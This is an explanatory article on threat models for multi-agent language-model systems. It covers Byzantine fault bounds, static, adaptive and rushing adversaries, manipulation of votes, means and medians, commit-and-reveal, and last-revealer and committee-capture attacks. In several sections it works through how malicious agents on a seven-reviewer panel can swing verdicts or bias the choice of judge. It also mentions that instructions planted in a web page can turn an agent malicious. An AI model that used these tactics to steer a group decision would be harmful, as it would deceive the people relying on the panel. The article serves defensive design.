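# Threat models for multi-agent AI systems: static and adaptive adversaries

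## Background: agents, rounds and the kinds of adversary

A multi-agent AI system is a group of programs, called agents, that work on a task together by exchanging text. Each agent has a large language model, a set of instructions and often its own tools or memory. Developers build these systems so that agents can split a long job or check one another's work, but each added agent also gives an attacker another way to attack the system. An agent may come from an untrusted supplier, or someone may break into the computer it runs on or intercept and alter the messages between two agents.

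A threat model defines what an attacker can and cannot do. Security claims are meaningful only relative to a threat model. For example, a group that withstands two lying agents planted in advance may still fail against an attacker who watches which agent the others defer to and then takes it over. Researchers in distributed computing and cryptography have studied such distinctions since about 1980, for computers that must agree even though some of them are faulty or hostile. Most of their vocabulary also applies to language models, but a few terms can mislead, and "adaptive" is probably the worst of them.

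### A panel of seven

Our example is a panel of seven agents that must decide whether a software update is safe to install. The panel works in rounds. In each round, every agent writes a verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", with its reasons, and sends it out. At the start of the next round, each agent reads the messages it received and may change its verdict. After the last round, an aggregation rule turns the seven verdicts into one answer. The rule may be a majority vote, a median if the answers are numbers, or another model that reads everything and writes a summary. In general there are n agents, of which f are malicious. In our example n is 7, and f will usually be 2.

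Multi-agent systems differ in which agents communicate with each other. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) describes a layout in which a manager agent breaks the user's task into subtasks and gives each one to a group of agents with the same role. The agents in a group answer without seeing one another's answers, and the manager applies the aggregation rule to the results. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies a panel with no manager, where agents send their answers directly to their neighbours. Each agent scores the incoming answers with its own model, discards a limited number of those that score below its own answer, and revises. In this second layout, a malicious agent with six neighbours can tell three of them "safe" and the other three "unsafe", which it couldn't do if it reported only to a manager.

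A Byzantine agent may deviate from its instructions in any way, including by telling different agents different things. An honest agent follows its instructions, though it may still make mistakes. This allowance for mistakes matters more for language models than for most computers, because an honest model can misread the update and confidently argue for the wrong verdict.

Lee and colleagues also count an agent as Byzantine if it follows the protocol but gets the answer wrong ("faulty Byzantine"). Their main test has seven agents: four strong models, two weaker ones and one hostile one. They count three of the seven as Byzantine, but only the hostile one is Byzantine under the definition above. Anyone comparing results has to check which definition applies, because one in seven is below the classical one-third bound on Byzantine agents and three in seven is above it.

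### The Byzantine generals and the one-third bound

*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) showed that three processors cannot tolerate one faulty processor if it can send inconsistent information to the other two. Engineers had previously assumed that three were enough. In 1982 the same researchers retold the problem as a story about an army.

Several divisions surround a city, and their generals can communicate only by messenger. Some generals are traitors. The loyal generals must settle on the same plan, and a few traitors must not be able to steer them into a bad one. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), reduce this to a single order that a commander sends to his lieutenants, with two conditions:

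- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

If the generals can do this once, they can repeat it with each general in turn as commander. Every loyal general then has the same list of opinions and can apply the same voting rule to it.

This cannot work with three generals if one is a traitor. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must attack, since the commander is loyal. Now suppose the commander is the traitor, and he orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 truthfully tells Lieutenant 1 that his order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has received the same two messages as before, so he attacks again. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 obeys his order to retreat,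 so the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

The same limit applies to larger groups. If a scheme let 3f generals reach agreement despite f traitors among them, three generals could each simulate a third of that army and so tolerate one traitor, which is impossible without signatures. Agreement among n generals therefore requires n > 3f when messages are unsigned. Lamport and colleagues show that the bound stays the same even if the loyal generals only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

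Above the bound, relaying messages is enough. With four generals, the commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he heard, and each takes the majority of the three values he holds. If one lieutenant lies, the other two each hold two true copies of the order and one false one, so the majority is correct. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they hold the same three values and reach the same result. Tolerating more traitors requires more layers of relaying. The panel of seven can tolerate two Byzantine reviewers but not three.

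Digital signatures raise the number of corrupted parties that a protocol can tolerate, because Lieutenant 2 can no longer invent an order that the commander never signed. *On the Round Complexity of Randomized Byzantine Agreement* (Cohen, Haitner and colleagues, 2019) gives the known limits for networks that run in rounds and have signatures and a trusted directory of keys. In these networks, broadcasting one sender's value works with any number of corrupted parties. Agreement among parties who each bring their own opinion needs an honest majority, since a malicious half could otherwise claim its opinion as the honest one and nobody could tell.

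These theorems don't guarantee that the agreed verdict is correct. *Communication Complexity of Byzantine Agreement, Revisited* (Abraham, Chan and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual definition: the honest parties end with the same output, and if they all started with the same input, that input is the output. If the five honest reviewers start out split three to two, the definition permits either verdict. Lamport and colleagues accepted this, reasoning that traitors can only swing a vote when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and that neither plan then counts as bad. That seems fair for a battle plan. But if the software update contains a back door, one verdict is plainly wrong, and an attacker can do real damage by tipping a three-to-two split without breaking agreement.

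The bound also assumes that panel members talk to each other. If a trustworthy manager collects every verdict instead, no reviewer can tell different listeners different things, and a majority vote returns the honest answer whenever the honest reviewers agree and outnumber the malicious ones. Either layout requires a known n. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent language-model systems, notes that some systems let agents join or create further agents during a run. The malicious share can then change, and a guarantee stated as a fraction is incomplete until the system defines who counts as a member.

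### Who, when and what

The number f says how many agents the attacker holds and very little else. Abraham, in *The power of the adversary*, lists five further decisions that a modeller has to make:

- The type of corruption. A passive attacker only learns what its parties see, a crash attacker can also stop them, an omission attacker can drop individual messages, and a Byzantine attacker can do anything with them.
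- Computing power, which decides whether the attacker can break cryptography.
- Adaptivity, meaning whether the attacker can choose its victims as it goes along.
- Visibility, from an attacker that sees every message and every party's internal state to one that sees only what its own parties see.
- Mobility, meaning whether the attacker can release one victim and take another in its place.

A threat model for a language-model panel depends mainly on who is malicious, when the attacker speaks, and what it can affect. People often conflate these three questions.

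A static adversary chooses which agents to control before the run, while an adaptive adversary chooses during the run, using what it has learned. The difference is clearest when a large system draws a small committee at random to do the work. Abraham and colleagues note that a static adversary controlling a minority of the agents will rarely control most of the committee, whereas an adaptive one waits for the draw and then corrupts the members. Abraham also grades adaptive adversaries by speed. They may be able to take over an agent only after a delay, only once it has finished sending its messages for the round, or immediately.

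Abraham and Efron (2026) note in *Settling The Round Complexity of Byzantine Agreement Against a Full-Information, Adaptive Adversary* that the distinction between static and adaptive adversaries disappears in theory for deterministic protocols. If nothing in the run is random, the attacker can work out beforehand which agents it would want to corrupt. This is of little use for a panel of language models, because models usually sample their words at random. Even if they didn't, a real attacker would seldom know the other agents' instructions well enough to predict what they would do.

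The second question is about timing. A rushing adversary sees the honest messages of a round before it sends its own for that round, so despite the name, it is the one that waits. A non-rushing adversary has to base its messages on earlier rounds. On a panel of language models, rushing may take no skill. If the software passes on each verdict as soon as it is ready, a malicious reviewer only has to answer slowly to see the others first. The software can prevent this by holding every verdict until all seven are in.

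A standard rushing adversary can read honest agents' messages but cannot change them. A channel attacker can read, alter, drop or delay messages between agents, but does not control the agents themselves. The original generals problem excludes this attacker because it assumes that every message arrives as the sender wrote it and that the receiver knows who sent it. The classic theorems therefore do not cover experiments in which someone intercepts agents' messages.

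After-the-fact removal is a hybrid power that falls between the two. The attacker sees a message leave, takes over its sender, and deletes the message before it arrives. Abraham and colleagues give the example of an attacker who controls the routers that carry many machines' traffic. This power affects how many messages and rounds a protocol needs, so researchers have to state whether their proofs allow it. Some definitions of rushing do allow it. In Efron's model, the attacker reads everything the honest parties have prepared for the round, then corrupts some of them and replaces what they were about to send. Cohen and colleagues define rushing only as the ability to read messages, and require an adaptive attacker to choose its next victims before it sees the round's messages.

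With the definitions kept apart in this way, the three choices combine freely:

| | Controls agents | Controls channels |
|---|---|---|
| Static, not rushing | Two reviewers, chosen beforehand, write their verdicts knowing only earlier rounds | The attacker holds two links, chosen beforehand, and swaps their messages for text it wrote before the round |
| Static, rushing | The same two reviewers wait for the other five verdicts, then write | The attacker reads the round's verdicts, then edits what crosses its two links |
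| Adaptive, not rushing | After round 1 the attacker takes over the most persuasive reviewer, which writes before seeing round 2 | After round 1 the attacker moves to that reviewer's link and replaces its next message unread |
| Adaptive, rushing | The attacker takes over the most persuasive reviewer and has it answer last | The attacker reads round 2 and only then picks which message to alter or drop |

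Yang and colleagues sort attackers by starting position instead. An attacker may control content outside the system, act through an ordinary user's access, control member agents, or control shared parts such as the coordinator or the router. Byzantine agents belong to the third position, and channel attackers mostly to the fourth. But an outside attacker can also make a member agent Byzantine by planting instructions in a web page. A reviewer that obeys them has deviated from its own instructions and counts as Byzantine from then on. Yang and colleagues also warn that position alone does not determine capability, which is a good reason to state the who, the when and the what separately.

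A static adversary fixes its list of agents in advance, but those agents can still say anything, react to anything and lie differently to each listener. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), language models try to settle on a common value. The adversary is static because the experimenters decide beforehand which agents are Byzantine. These agents are told to stop the honest agents from converging, and they receive everyone's proposals each round. When the group votes on whether to end the game, they are advised in the prompt to vote "stop" only if the honest agents have already reached consensus. Static adversaries in proofs can also lie selectively. Several of the lower bounds by Cohen and colleagues use a static adversary whose parties behave towards some recipients as if they held one input, and towards the rest as if they held the other.

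### The other meanings of "adaptive"

Papers on AI security often use the word "adaptive", but they seldom mean that the attacker picks its victims during the run. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that an agent will read), distinguishes two other meanings in a footnote. A "defense-adaptive" attacker knows the defence and designs its attack against it, which is what machine-learning researchers tend to mean by "adaptive". An "iterative-adaptive" attacker refines its attack through repeated interaction with the target, which is what security researchers tend to mean.

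Plainer names are "defence-aware attacker" and "multi-turn attacker". The multi-turn attacker rewrites its next message based on the target's earlier replies, either within one conversation or across many fresh attempts. The iterative attacks that He and colleagues test can use hundreds of queries per task, all against the same agent, and no participant changes sides during the attack.

Other papers use "adaptive" in different ways. Wang and colleagues use "adaptive attacks" to mean attacks tailored to their own aggregation rule, so the attacker is defence-aware. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) leaves adaptive attacks to future work and defines them as repeatedly optimising inputs against a known judge model, which combines defence-awareness with adjustment over repeated attempts. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (2025) uses "Multi-round Adaptive" in its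 subtitle to describe a method that adjusts its tampering from round to round. That attacker works on the channel and doesn't take over any agents.

"Static" also has more than one meaning. In *PIPETTE*, a static attack is one where the attacker places pre-written text in the agent's path once and never looks at the result, which in ordinary English would be called "scripted". A static adversary in the older sense can be both multi-turn and defence-aware. It is clearer to use "adaptive" on its own only for the attacker that chooses its victims during the run, and to use the longer names for everything else.

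### When an attack needs to read

Many attackers can read the other agents' messages, but fewer need to. To test whether an attack does, researchers can run it twice, first with its live view of the honest messages and then with a recording of another run or a guess instead. If the attack fails the second time, it needs to read the live messages. Yang and colleagues recommend a similar check for whether a harm depends on interaction, by removing the interaction and seeing if the harm persists, shrinks or vanishes.

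Suppose the two malicious reviewers want the panel to answer "unsafe". They vote "unsafe" whatever the others say, and as far as the votes go, reading gains them nothing. (It might help them to write a sharper rebuttal, which is something an experiment would have to measure.)

The attacker might instead want to stop the panel from reaching a decision, which takes five matching votes out of seven. If the honest reviewers split four to one, the attacker can block a decision by giving both malicious votes to the weaker side, which makes the count four to three. Giving both to the stronger side makes it six to one, and splitting them makes it five to two, so the panel decides in either case. The attacker therefore needs to know which side is ahead. An attacker who can't see the honest votes will guess correctly half the time if both verdicts are equally likely to lead. If honest reviewers favour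 "safe" on nine updates out of ten, guessing that "safe" is ahead works nearly as well as seeing the votes.

The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches its goal, therefore usually drops. How far it drops depends on how predictable the honest agents are, and seven copies of one model may be very predictable. The recording also has to be fair, so it should come from a comparable task with the models' answers sampled afresh. In a long discussion, it will miss whatever the honest agents would have said in reply to the attacker.

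Reading comes in degrees, and it helps to name the one that an attack depends on:

- No reading. The attacker writes from the task and its own instructions.
- Reading earlier rounds. Any member of a panel whose agents talk to each other can do this, since it has received those messages. Theorists also study a "late adversary", which in round r sees the run only up to some earlier round r−d, as Efron describes.
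- Reading the current round, which is rushing. In Abraham's version the attacker sees the messages addressed to the agents it controls, and no others.
- Reading other agents' private messages, meaning messages between honest agents or from an honest agent to the manager. In the full-information model the attacker sees all of these and the agents' internal states too. With private channels it learns only who wrote to whom and how much.

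How much an ordinary malicious member can read depends on the layout. In the managed panel of Wang and colleagues, honest reviewers send their verdicts only to the manager, so a malicious reviewer can't see them however long it waits. To read them, it would have to break into the private channels. To find the worst case, Wang and colleagues test an attacker that knows all the honest responses, but they concede that this setting may have limited applicability in practice. They treat an attacker that sees only its own agents' responses as more practical.

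## Proofs about an adversary that speaks last

For a simple aggregation rule, one can derive mathematically what an attacker gains by seeing a round's honest messages before sending its own. The attacker may gain total control or nothing, depending on how the rule combines the messages and how well the attacker could have guessed the honest ones.

### A coin toss by three agents

Three agents need a random bit. Each sends 0 or 1, and the result is the XOR of the three, which is 1 if an odd number of them sent 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the third agent is malicious and wants the result to be 1. If it sees the other two bits first, it can send 0 when they differ and 1 when they match, so the result is always 1.

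If no agent can see another's bit before sending its own, an attacker can't bias the result as long as one honest agent chooses its bit with a fair coin toss. Whatever the other two bits are, one outcome of the toss makes the result 1 and the other makes it 0, so both results are equally likely even if two of the three agents are malicious. A language model asked for a random bit may favour one answer, so the honest agent's bit should come from ordinary software.

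The panel of seven can use the same arithmetic to choose a judge. It numbers its members 0 to 6, has each one send a number in that range, and appoints the member whose number is the remainder when the sum is divided by seven. The last sender can see the other six numbers and so choose the judge. A random speaking order chosen this way has the same weakness, because the last sender can pick any of the 5,040 possible orders.

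One remedy is to fix every agent's number in advance. In Micali's agreement protocol, as Cohen and colleagues describe it, each party computes its number from its identity and the round, using a secret key and a function whose output the others can check. The party with the smallest number leads. A malicious party can't choose its number, but if its number is the smallest, it can send that number to only some of the other parties, so that they disagree with each other about who leads.

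### Where to put two votes

Now suppose seven honest agents and two malicious ones choose among three answers, A, B and C, by plurality. The honest votes split 3 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C, and the attacker only wants A to lose. If it puts both votes on B, B beats A by 5 to 3, but putting both on C creates a three-way tie that A may win. An attacker that has read the honest votes knows to choose B.

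This split is kinder to a blind attacker than it looks, because one vote on B and one on C also defeats A, by 4 to 3, and would do so if B and C changed places. Reading matters more when A has four honest votes:

| Honest votes for A, B, C | Both malicious votes on B | One on B, one on C | Both on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 1 | B wins 5 to 3 | B wins 4 to 3 | Three-way tie |
| 4, 3, 0 | B wins 5 to 4 | A and B tie | A wins |
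| 4, 0, 3 | A wins | A and C tie | C wins 5 to 4 |

A has four votes, so the challenger needs both malicious votes to win outright. An attacker that can't tell whether B or C is the challenger has to guess or accept a tie.

With only two possible answers, an attacker that wants the wrong one to win gains nothing by reading the other agents' votes before casting its own. It can always vote for the wrong answer, because an extra vote for an answer can never make that answer lose.

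Conitzer, Walsh and Xia (2011), in *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information*, prove general results for a single strategic voter who ranks the options. They call a false vote a dominating manipulation if it never leads to a worse result than the sincere vote and sometimes leads to a better one, given what the voter knows. When the voter knows every other vote and there are at least three options, any rule under which every option can win sometimes allows such a manipulation, unless one voter dictates the result. When the voter knows nothing about the other votes, plurality allows none, provided there are at least 6(m − 2) other voters for m options. With three options, that means six other voters, so seven honest agents are enough.

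This protection is limited because it only excludes lies that carry no risk. An attacker with nothing to lose will still tell a lie that works half the time. The theorem is more useful as advice on what to publish during a vote. Conitzer and colleagues point out that under plurality, announcing the current leader gives the strategic voter no safe lie, but announcing the scores does give one. A voter who sees that their favourite is too far behind can switch to a second choice that might still win.

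### Averages and medians

Nine honest agents estimate some quantity, and their reports sum to 900. A tenth agent wants the mean of all ten to be 120. The ten reports must then sum to 1,200, so it sends 300. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that, in general, if a rule adds up the reports with fixed non-zero weights, one Byzantine participant can force any result. The paper's formula for the malicious report includes the weighted sum of the others, so an attacker who wants an exact result must read the other reports before sending its own.

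An attacker that can't read the honest reports can still steer the mean approximately if it knows their distribution. Suppose nine honest reports centre on 100 and vary independently with a standard deviation of 10, so their sum has a standard deviation of 30. If the attacker sends 300 to bring the mean of all ten reports to 120, the mean typically lands within about 3 of that target, or 0.3 of the honest standard deviation. With 99 honest agents, the typical miss falls to 0.1 of the honest standard deviation. If the attacker only needs the mean to exceed 120, it can send 360 against nine honest agents and succeed in about 98% of runs, assuming the errors are roughly normal.

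So hiding the honest reports does little to protect the mean. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) demonstrates this in distributed training, where many machines propose changes to a model and a server combines them. The attacker sees only the data on the machines it controls, but the honest machines draw their data from the same distribution, so it can estimate what they will send. Small changes to many parameters were then enough to defeat the defences of the time. Wang and colleagues use a similar method for a language-model attacker that can't read the honest answers, generating stand-ins for them with different prompts, models and random seeds.

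The honest agents' average is harder to guess when they share errors. Seven copies of one model may all misread the same document, and averaging their answers doesn't reduce a shared error. But an attacker who can run the same model on the same document can probably predict that error.

Taking the median limits both attackers. As Blanchard and colleagues note, when fewer than half of the values are malicious, the median always lies between two honest values. With ten reports, the median is the midpoint of the fifth and sixth smallest. An attacker that wants it as high as possible can send a million without reading the honest reports, and the median will be the midpoint of the fifth and sixth smallest honest reports. Reading them first can't push the median higher, though it would let the attacker aim for an exact value within the limits.

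Some rules that look robust fail even against a blind attacker. Blanchard and colleagues consider a rule that picks the report with the smallest total squared distance to the rest, which is the report nearest to the overall average. Two malicious agents can defeat it together. With the same nine honest reports, one sends 1,200, which pulls the average of the ten to 210, and the other sends 210. The honest reports are around 110 away from that average, so the rule still returns exactly 210 even if the attacker misjudged their sum by 30.

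### Bids and copied answers

In an auction, the value of reading the other bids first depends on the payment rule. Suppose agents bid for a job, and the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. The honest bids are 40 and 55, and the attacker would pay up to 80. If it reads those bids first, it can win by bidding 56, but otherwise it risks overpaying or losing.

In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the runner-up's bid, the attacker can bid 80 without reading the rival's bid of 55 and still pay 55. Reading the bid does help an attacker that wants a rival to overpay. If the rival bids 100, the attacker can bid 99 so that the rival pays 99. An attacker that tries to raise the price without reading the bid might win the auction by accident.

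Copying is the clearest example of an attack that requires the attacker to read another agent's answer first. A system that rewards correct answers may reward an agent that did no work. A system that takes a vote may count one agent's mistake twice, as if two agents had reached the same answer independently.

Ordinary broadcast ensures that everyone receives the same message from a sender, but it doesn't stop a later sender from using that message to choose its own. Simultaneous broadcast does. *Information-theoretic security without an honest majority* (2007) defines it as a set of broadcast channels in which no participant's input can depend on another's. *Universally Composable Simultaneous Broadcast against a Dishonest Majority and Applications* (Arapinis, Kocsis and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to work by Chor and others in 1985, and lists coin flipping, electronic voting and fair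 bidding among its uses. Intuitively, hiding information helps because an attack that can't depend on the hidden information behaves more like an accidental failure (Beaver, 1990, *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems*).

### Commit and reveal

A trusted manager can provide simultaneous broadcast by holding back the messages. Commit and reveal is for groups that have no such manager. It works as follows:

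1. Each agent writes its full message and draws a long random number, called a salt or nonce.
2. It puts its name, the task, the message and the salt through a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint, and sends only the fingerprint.
3. Everyone waits until all the fingerprints are in.
4. Each agent sends its message and its salt.
5. The others recompute the fingerprint and reject any message that doesn't match.

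The fingerprint commits the agent to its message because nobody can feasibly find a second message that produces the same fingerprint. The salt keeps the message secret. Without it, an attacker could hash both possible verdicts and see which one matches. Including the agent's name stops an attacker from copying another agent's fingerprint and later its opening. The sealed message should also include the agent's reasons. Otherwise, a malicious reviewer could commit to its vote and still write its arguments after reading everyone else's.

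Designs for language-model agents already use the procedure. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes a sealed-bid auction in which the opened bid and nonce must match the earlier hash. The auction runs on top of A2A, a protocol for messages between agents. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) applies the procedure to language models that grade other models. The judge commits to its score with a secret salt, the candidate reveals its identity, and the judge then opens the score, so it can't adjust the score after learning whose answer it was.

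### Refusing to open

One agent has to open its message last, and by then it has seen all the others. It can't change its own message, but it can refuse to open it, which *Commit-Reveal²* (Lee and Gee, 2025) calls a last-revealer attack. How much this helps the agent depends on how the software handles the missing message.

If the software in the earlier three-agent toss leaves out unopened bits, an attacker that commits to 1 controls the result completely despite the seals, because opening its bit flips the result and withholding it doesn't. If the software instead replaces a missing bit with a fresh fair one, the attacker opens its bit when that gives the result it wants and otherwise withholds it to get a second chance. It then gets the result it wants three times out of four.

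An adversary that opens last can bias the choice of a judge in the same way. Suppose agents 0 and 3 on the panel of seven are malicious, open last, and have committed to the numbers 1 and 2. By opening both numbers, either or neither, they can add 0, 1, 2 or 3 to the honest total. One of these options always makes agent 0 or agent 3 the judge, whereas a random choice would do so in two draws out of seven. If the software bars any agent that refuses to open from becoming judge, one of the pair can still become judge in four draws out of seven.

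Ethereum, a large blockchain, faces this problem with real money at risk. It divides time into epochs of 32 slots and randomly picks a validator, a participant who has deposited currency as collateral, to propose a block in each slot. The picks depend on a shared value called RANDAO. Each proposer signs the epoch number and XORs a hash of the signature into that value. Alpturer and Weinberg (2024), in *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum*, explain that a proposer can't choose its contribution, because only one signature is valid, but it can withhold its block. An attacker that holds the last k slots of an epoch can therefore compute 2^k possible values and pick the best one, though it loses the reward for every block it withholds.

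Alpturer and Weinberg find that an attacker playing optimally proposes 5.048% of the blocks with 5% of the stake, 10.19% with 10%, and 20.68% with 20%. These gains are small because the attacker seldom holds the last slots and forfeits each block it withholds. *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026) extends the model to other rewards. The incentive to manipulate grows if part of a missed block's reward passes to the next proposer, or if consecutive blocks are worth more than the same number of separate ones. A heavier penalty for missing slots near the end of an epoch can make honest play the best strategy again. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) describes a contract through which the last proposers can auction their choice to others, so the attacker doesn't need to care about the outcome.

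Ethereum's small percentages are a poor guide to the risk for a panel of agents, because an agent that times out usually forfeits nothing and a panel of seven has far fewer honest members to speak after the malicious ones. Lee and Gee suggest randomising the order in which participants open their commitments, using a first layer of commit and reveal to set the order for the second. On the panel of seven, two malicious agents would then hold both of the last places in only one draw out of 21, but one of them would still open last in two draws out of seven.

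### Cleve's bound

More rounds can reduce this bias, but they can't remove it when half the participants may be malicious. *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (Cleve, 1986) proved this for two processors that take turns sending messages for r rounds and then each output a bit. If the two bits match with probability at least ½ + ε when both processors are honest, then one processor can cheat to bias the other's output by at least ε/(4r + 1), where the bias is how far the probability of a 0 or a 1 rises above one half. If honest processors always match, ε is ½, and a ten-round protocol leaves a bias of at least 1/82, or about 1.2 percentage points.

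The cheating processor only has to quit at the right time. At every point, each processor has a default bit, which it will output if the other sends nothing more. Before the first message, the two default bits are independent, so if they are fair, they match half the time. (If they aren't fair, a cheater can produce a bias by quitting at the start.) By the end, they match with probability ½ + ε, so the probability of a match must rise somewhere in between.

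At a step where agreement between the default bits improves, one processor's default bit matches the bit the other will hold after the next message more often than it matches the other's current bit. The cheater follows the protocol up to that step and checks its own default bit. If the bit is the one it wants, it sends one more message and then quits. Otherwise it quits immediately. Cleve lists 4r + 1 such strategies and shows that their average bias is at least ε/(4r + 1), so at least one of them achieves that much bias. For larger groups, he splits the processors into two halves and treats each half as one processor.

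Protocols can come close to this limit. Cleve describes a two-processor protocol that repeats the toss r times and takes the majority. Quitting changes the count by at most one, which matters only when the count is nearly even, so the bias is proportional to 1/√r. Moran, Naor and Segev, in *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss*, later reached the optimal 1/r for two parties. When the number of parties n exceeds log r, the best known bias is n/√r, according to *Tighter Bounds on Multi-Party Coin Flipping via Augmented Weak Martingales* (2021).

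The panel of seven can do better, because only two of its members are malicious. *Fair Coin Flipping* (2021) notes that completely fair protocols exist when most parties are honest. The panel can use secret sharing, in which each agent splits its number into seven shares, one per member, so that any four shares recover the number and three reveal nothing about it. If a malicious agent refuses to open its number, the five honest agents can open it themselves. A full protocol also has to check that the shares are consistent. *Flipping coins in many pockets (byzantine agreement on uniformly random values)* gives a protocol for choosing a leader uniformly at random when fewer than half the processors are faulty. With broadcast, it takes three rounds. Over private lines, it takes 3t + 3 rounds with t faulty processors, or nine rounds for this panel.

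Arapinis and colleagues protect even a group with a malicious majority by using time-lock encryption, which lets anyone open a message after a delay. An attacker has to decide whether to take part before it can know the result, and it can't stop the others from opening a message it has already sent. Cleve's bound doesn't apply here because it relies on the attacker always having time to work out its default bit before deciding whether to quit. The bound also relies on the processors taking turns. If a channel guaranteed that neither processor's message could depend on the other's, they could produce a fair bit by each sending one random bit and taking the XOR of the two.

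### Chats in which someone always speaks last

In many multi-agent systems, agents take turns by design. In a group chat, each agent reads the conversation so far and adds to it, so the agent in seat seven has read six contributions from the current round before it writes, while the agent in seat one has read none. A malicious agent in seat seven is therefore a rushing adversary without delaying anything or breaking any rule. For a chat with a fixed order, "two malicious reviewers" is an incomplete threat model, because the pair can do more from seats six and seven than from seats one and two.

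Other systems let agents answer independently first. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) describes formats where agents respond to earlier agents' solutions, but also one called collective refinement, where each agent first answers alone and then receives all the other answers at once. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) similarly uses a committee of five agents that answer independently in the first round and revise their answers in the second. In the negotiations of *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), every voter sees the current proposal and the history of completed rounds, but not the votes already cast in the same stage.

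Such a vote is simultaneous if no voter's prompt contains another's vote from the same round, even if the software queries the models one after another. This protects only what is new in each round. Earlier rounds don't help an attacker predict a coin toss, which uses fresh bits every time. But a reviewer that answered "safe" in round 1 will probably answer "safe" again in round 2, so an attacker that has read round 1 gains little from reading round 2.

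Asynchronous systems make it harder to keep anyone from speaking last, because messages can take any amount of time. The software can't distinguish a slow agent from one that will never answer. If two of the seven agents may be malicious, the software can wait for only five verdicts without risking waiting forever. Those five may include both malicious verdicts, written after reading three honest ones, while the other two honest verdicts are still on their way.

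Theorists often assume worst-case timing even in systems with rounds. King and Saia (2010), in *Breaking the O(n^2) Bit Barrier*, let their rushing adversary control the order in which messages arrive within each round. A deadline gives an asynchronous panel something like rounds, but it prevents rushing only if the software also hides the verdicts until the deadline and rejects late ones.

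## Proofs about an adversary that picks its victims during the run

Suppose a system has 100 agents and an attacker can control 20 of them. To save work, the software draws five agents at random to form a committee, which decides by majority. The attacker captures the committee if it controls at least three of the five members.

A static adversary must choose its 20 agents before the draw. There are 75,287,520 possible committees of five, and it holds a majority on 4,005,504 of them, or 5.3%:

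| Malicious members | Ways to pick them | Ways to pick the honest members | Committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,140 | 3,160 | 3,602,400 |
| 4 | 4,845 | 80 | 387,600 |
| 5 | 15,504 | 1 | 15,504 |

An adaptive adversary waits for the draw and takes over any three members. It captures the committee every time and has 17 takeovers left.

Enlarging the committee helps much more against the static adversary. With 15 members, the static adversary's chance of success falls to about 0.18%. The adaptive adversary now needs eight takeovers instead of three, but it still always succeeds. It fails only if the committee has at least 40 members, because a majority is then more than 20 agents.

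### Why the difference depends on randomness

If a fixed rule picks the committee, such as choosing the five agents with the lowest serial numbers, a static adversary can apply the rule and corrupt three of those agents in advance. In any deterministic protocol, an attacker that knows the inputs likewise learns nothing by waiting to choose its victims.

A random draw therefore protects the committee only if the attacker has to choose its victims before the draw. If the software draws a committee once and keeps it for months, an attacker that arrives later can choose its victims from a fixed list.

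### How long an attacker can delay agreement

When all the agents take part in reaching agreement, an adaptive adversary has no small committee to capture, but it can still cause delay. Deterministic protocols that tolerate f Byzantine agents need at least f + 1 rounds in the worst case. Randomised protocols can be faster. Agents that can't settle on a value toss a shared coin, and one lucky toss brings them into agreement, so the adversary tries to spoil the tosses.

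*Improved Byzantine Agreement under an Adaptive Adversary* (Dufoulon and Pandurangan, 2025) reviews earlier results for the full-information model, in which the adversary sees every message and internal state and has unlimited computing power. Against a static, rushing adversary, a 2006 protocol by Goldwasser, Pavlov and Vaikuntanathan takes about log n rounds. Against an adaptive adversary, a 1985 protocol by Chor and Coan takes about f/log n rounds. Chor and Coan assumed that the adversary doesn't rush, but their protocol is easy to adapt to one that does. In 1998, Bar-Joseph and Ben-Or proved that every protocol needs at least about f/√(n log n) rounds against an adaptive, rushing adversary, even if the adversary can only crash agents.

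Dufoulon and Pandurangan's protocol narrows this gap by lowering the upper bound, and Efron has since narrowed it further by raising the lower bound. Both results assume an adaptive, rushing adversary with full information. The table sets every hidden constant to one and uses natural logarithms, so its numbers show only how the formulas grow.

| Result | Adversary | Rounds | n = 100, f = 20 | n = 1,000,000, f = 200,000 |
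|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any deterministic protocol, lower bound | Static or adaptive | f + 1 | 21 | 200,001 |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, protocol | Static | log n | 5 | 14 |
| Chor and Coan, protocol | Adaptive | f/log n | 4 | 14,476 |
| Dufoulon and Pandurangan, protocol | Adaptive | The smaller of f² log n/n and f/log n | 4 | 14,476 |
| Bar-Joseph and Ben-Or, lower bound | Adaptive | f/√(n log n) | 0.9 | 54 |
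| Efron, lower bound | Adaptive | f²/(n log n) | 0.9 | 2,895 |

The static and adaptive cases differ greatly for a million agents, but for a panel of a hundred, the lower bounds fall below one round and so rule out nothing. The delay also depends on what the attacker can see. Efron notes that protocols reach agreement in a constant or nearly constant expected number of rounds, even against an adaptive adversary, if channels are private or if the attacker can't break cryptography or see internal states.

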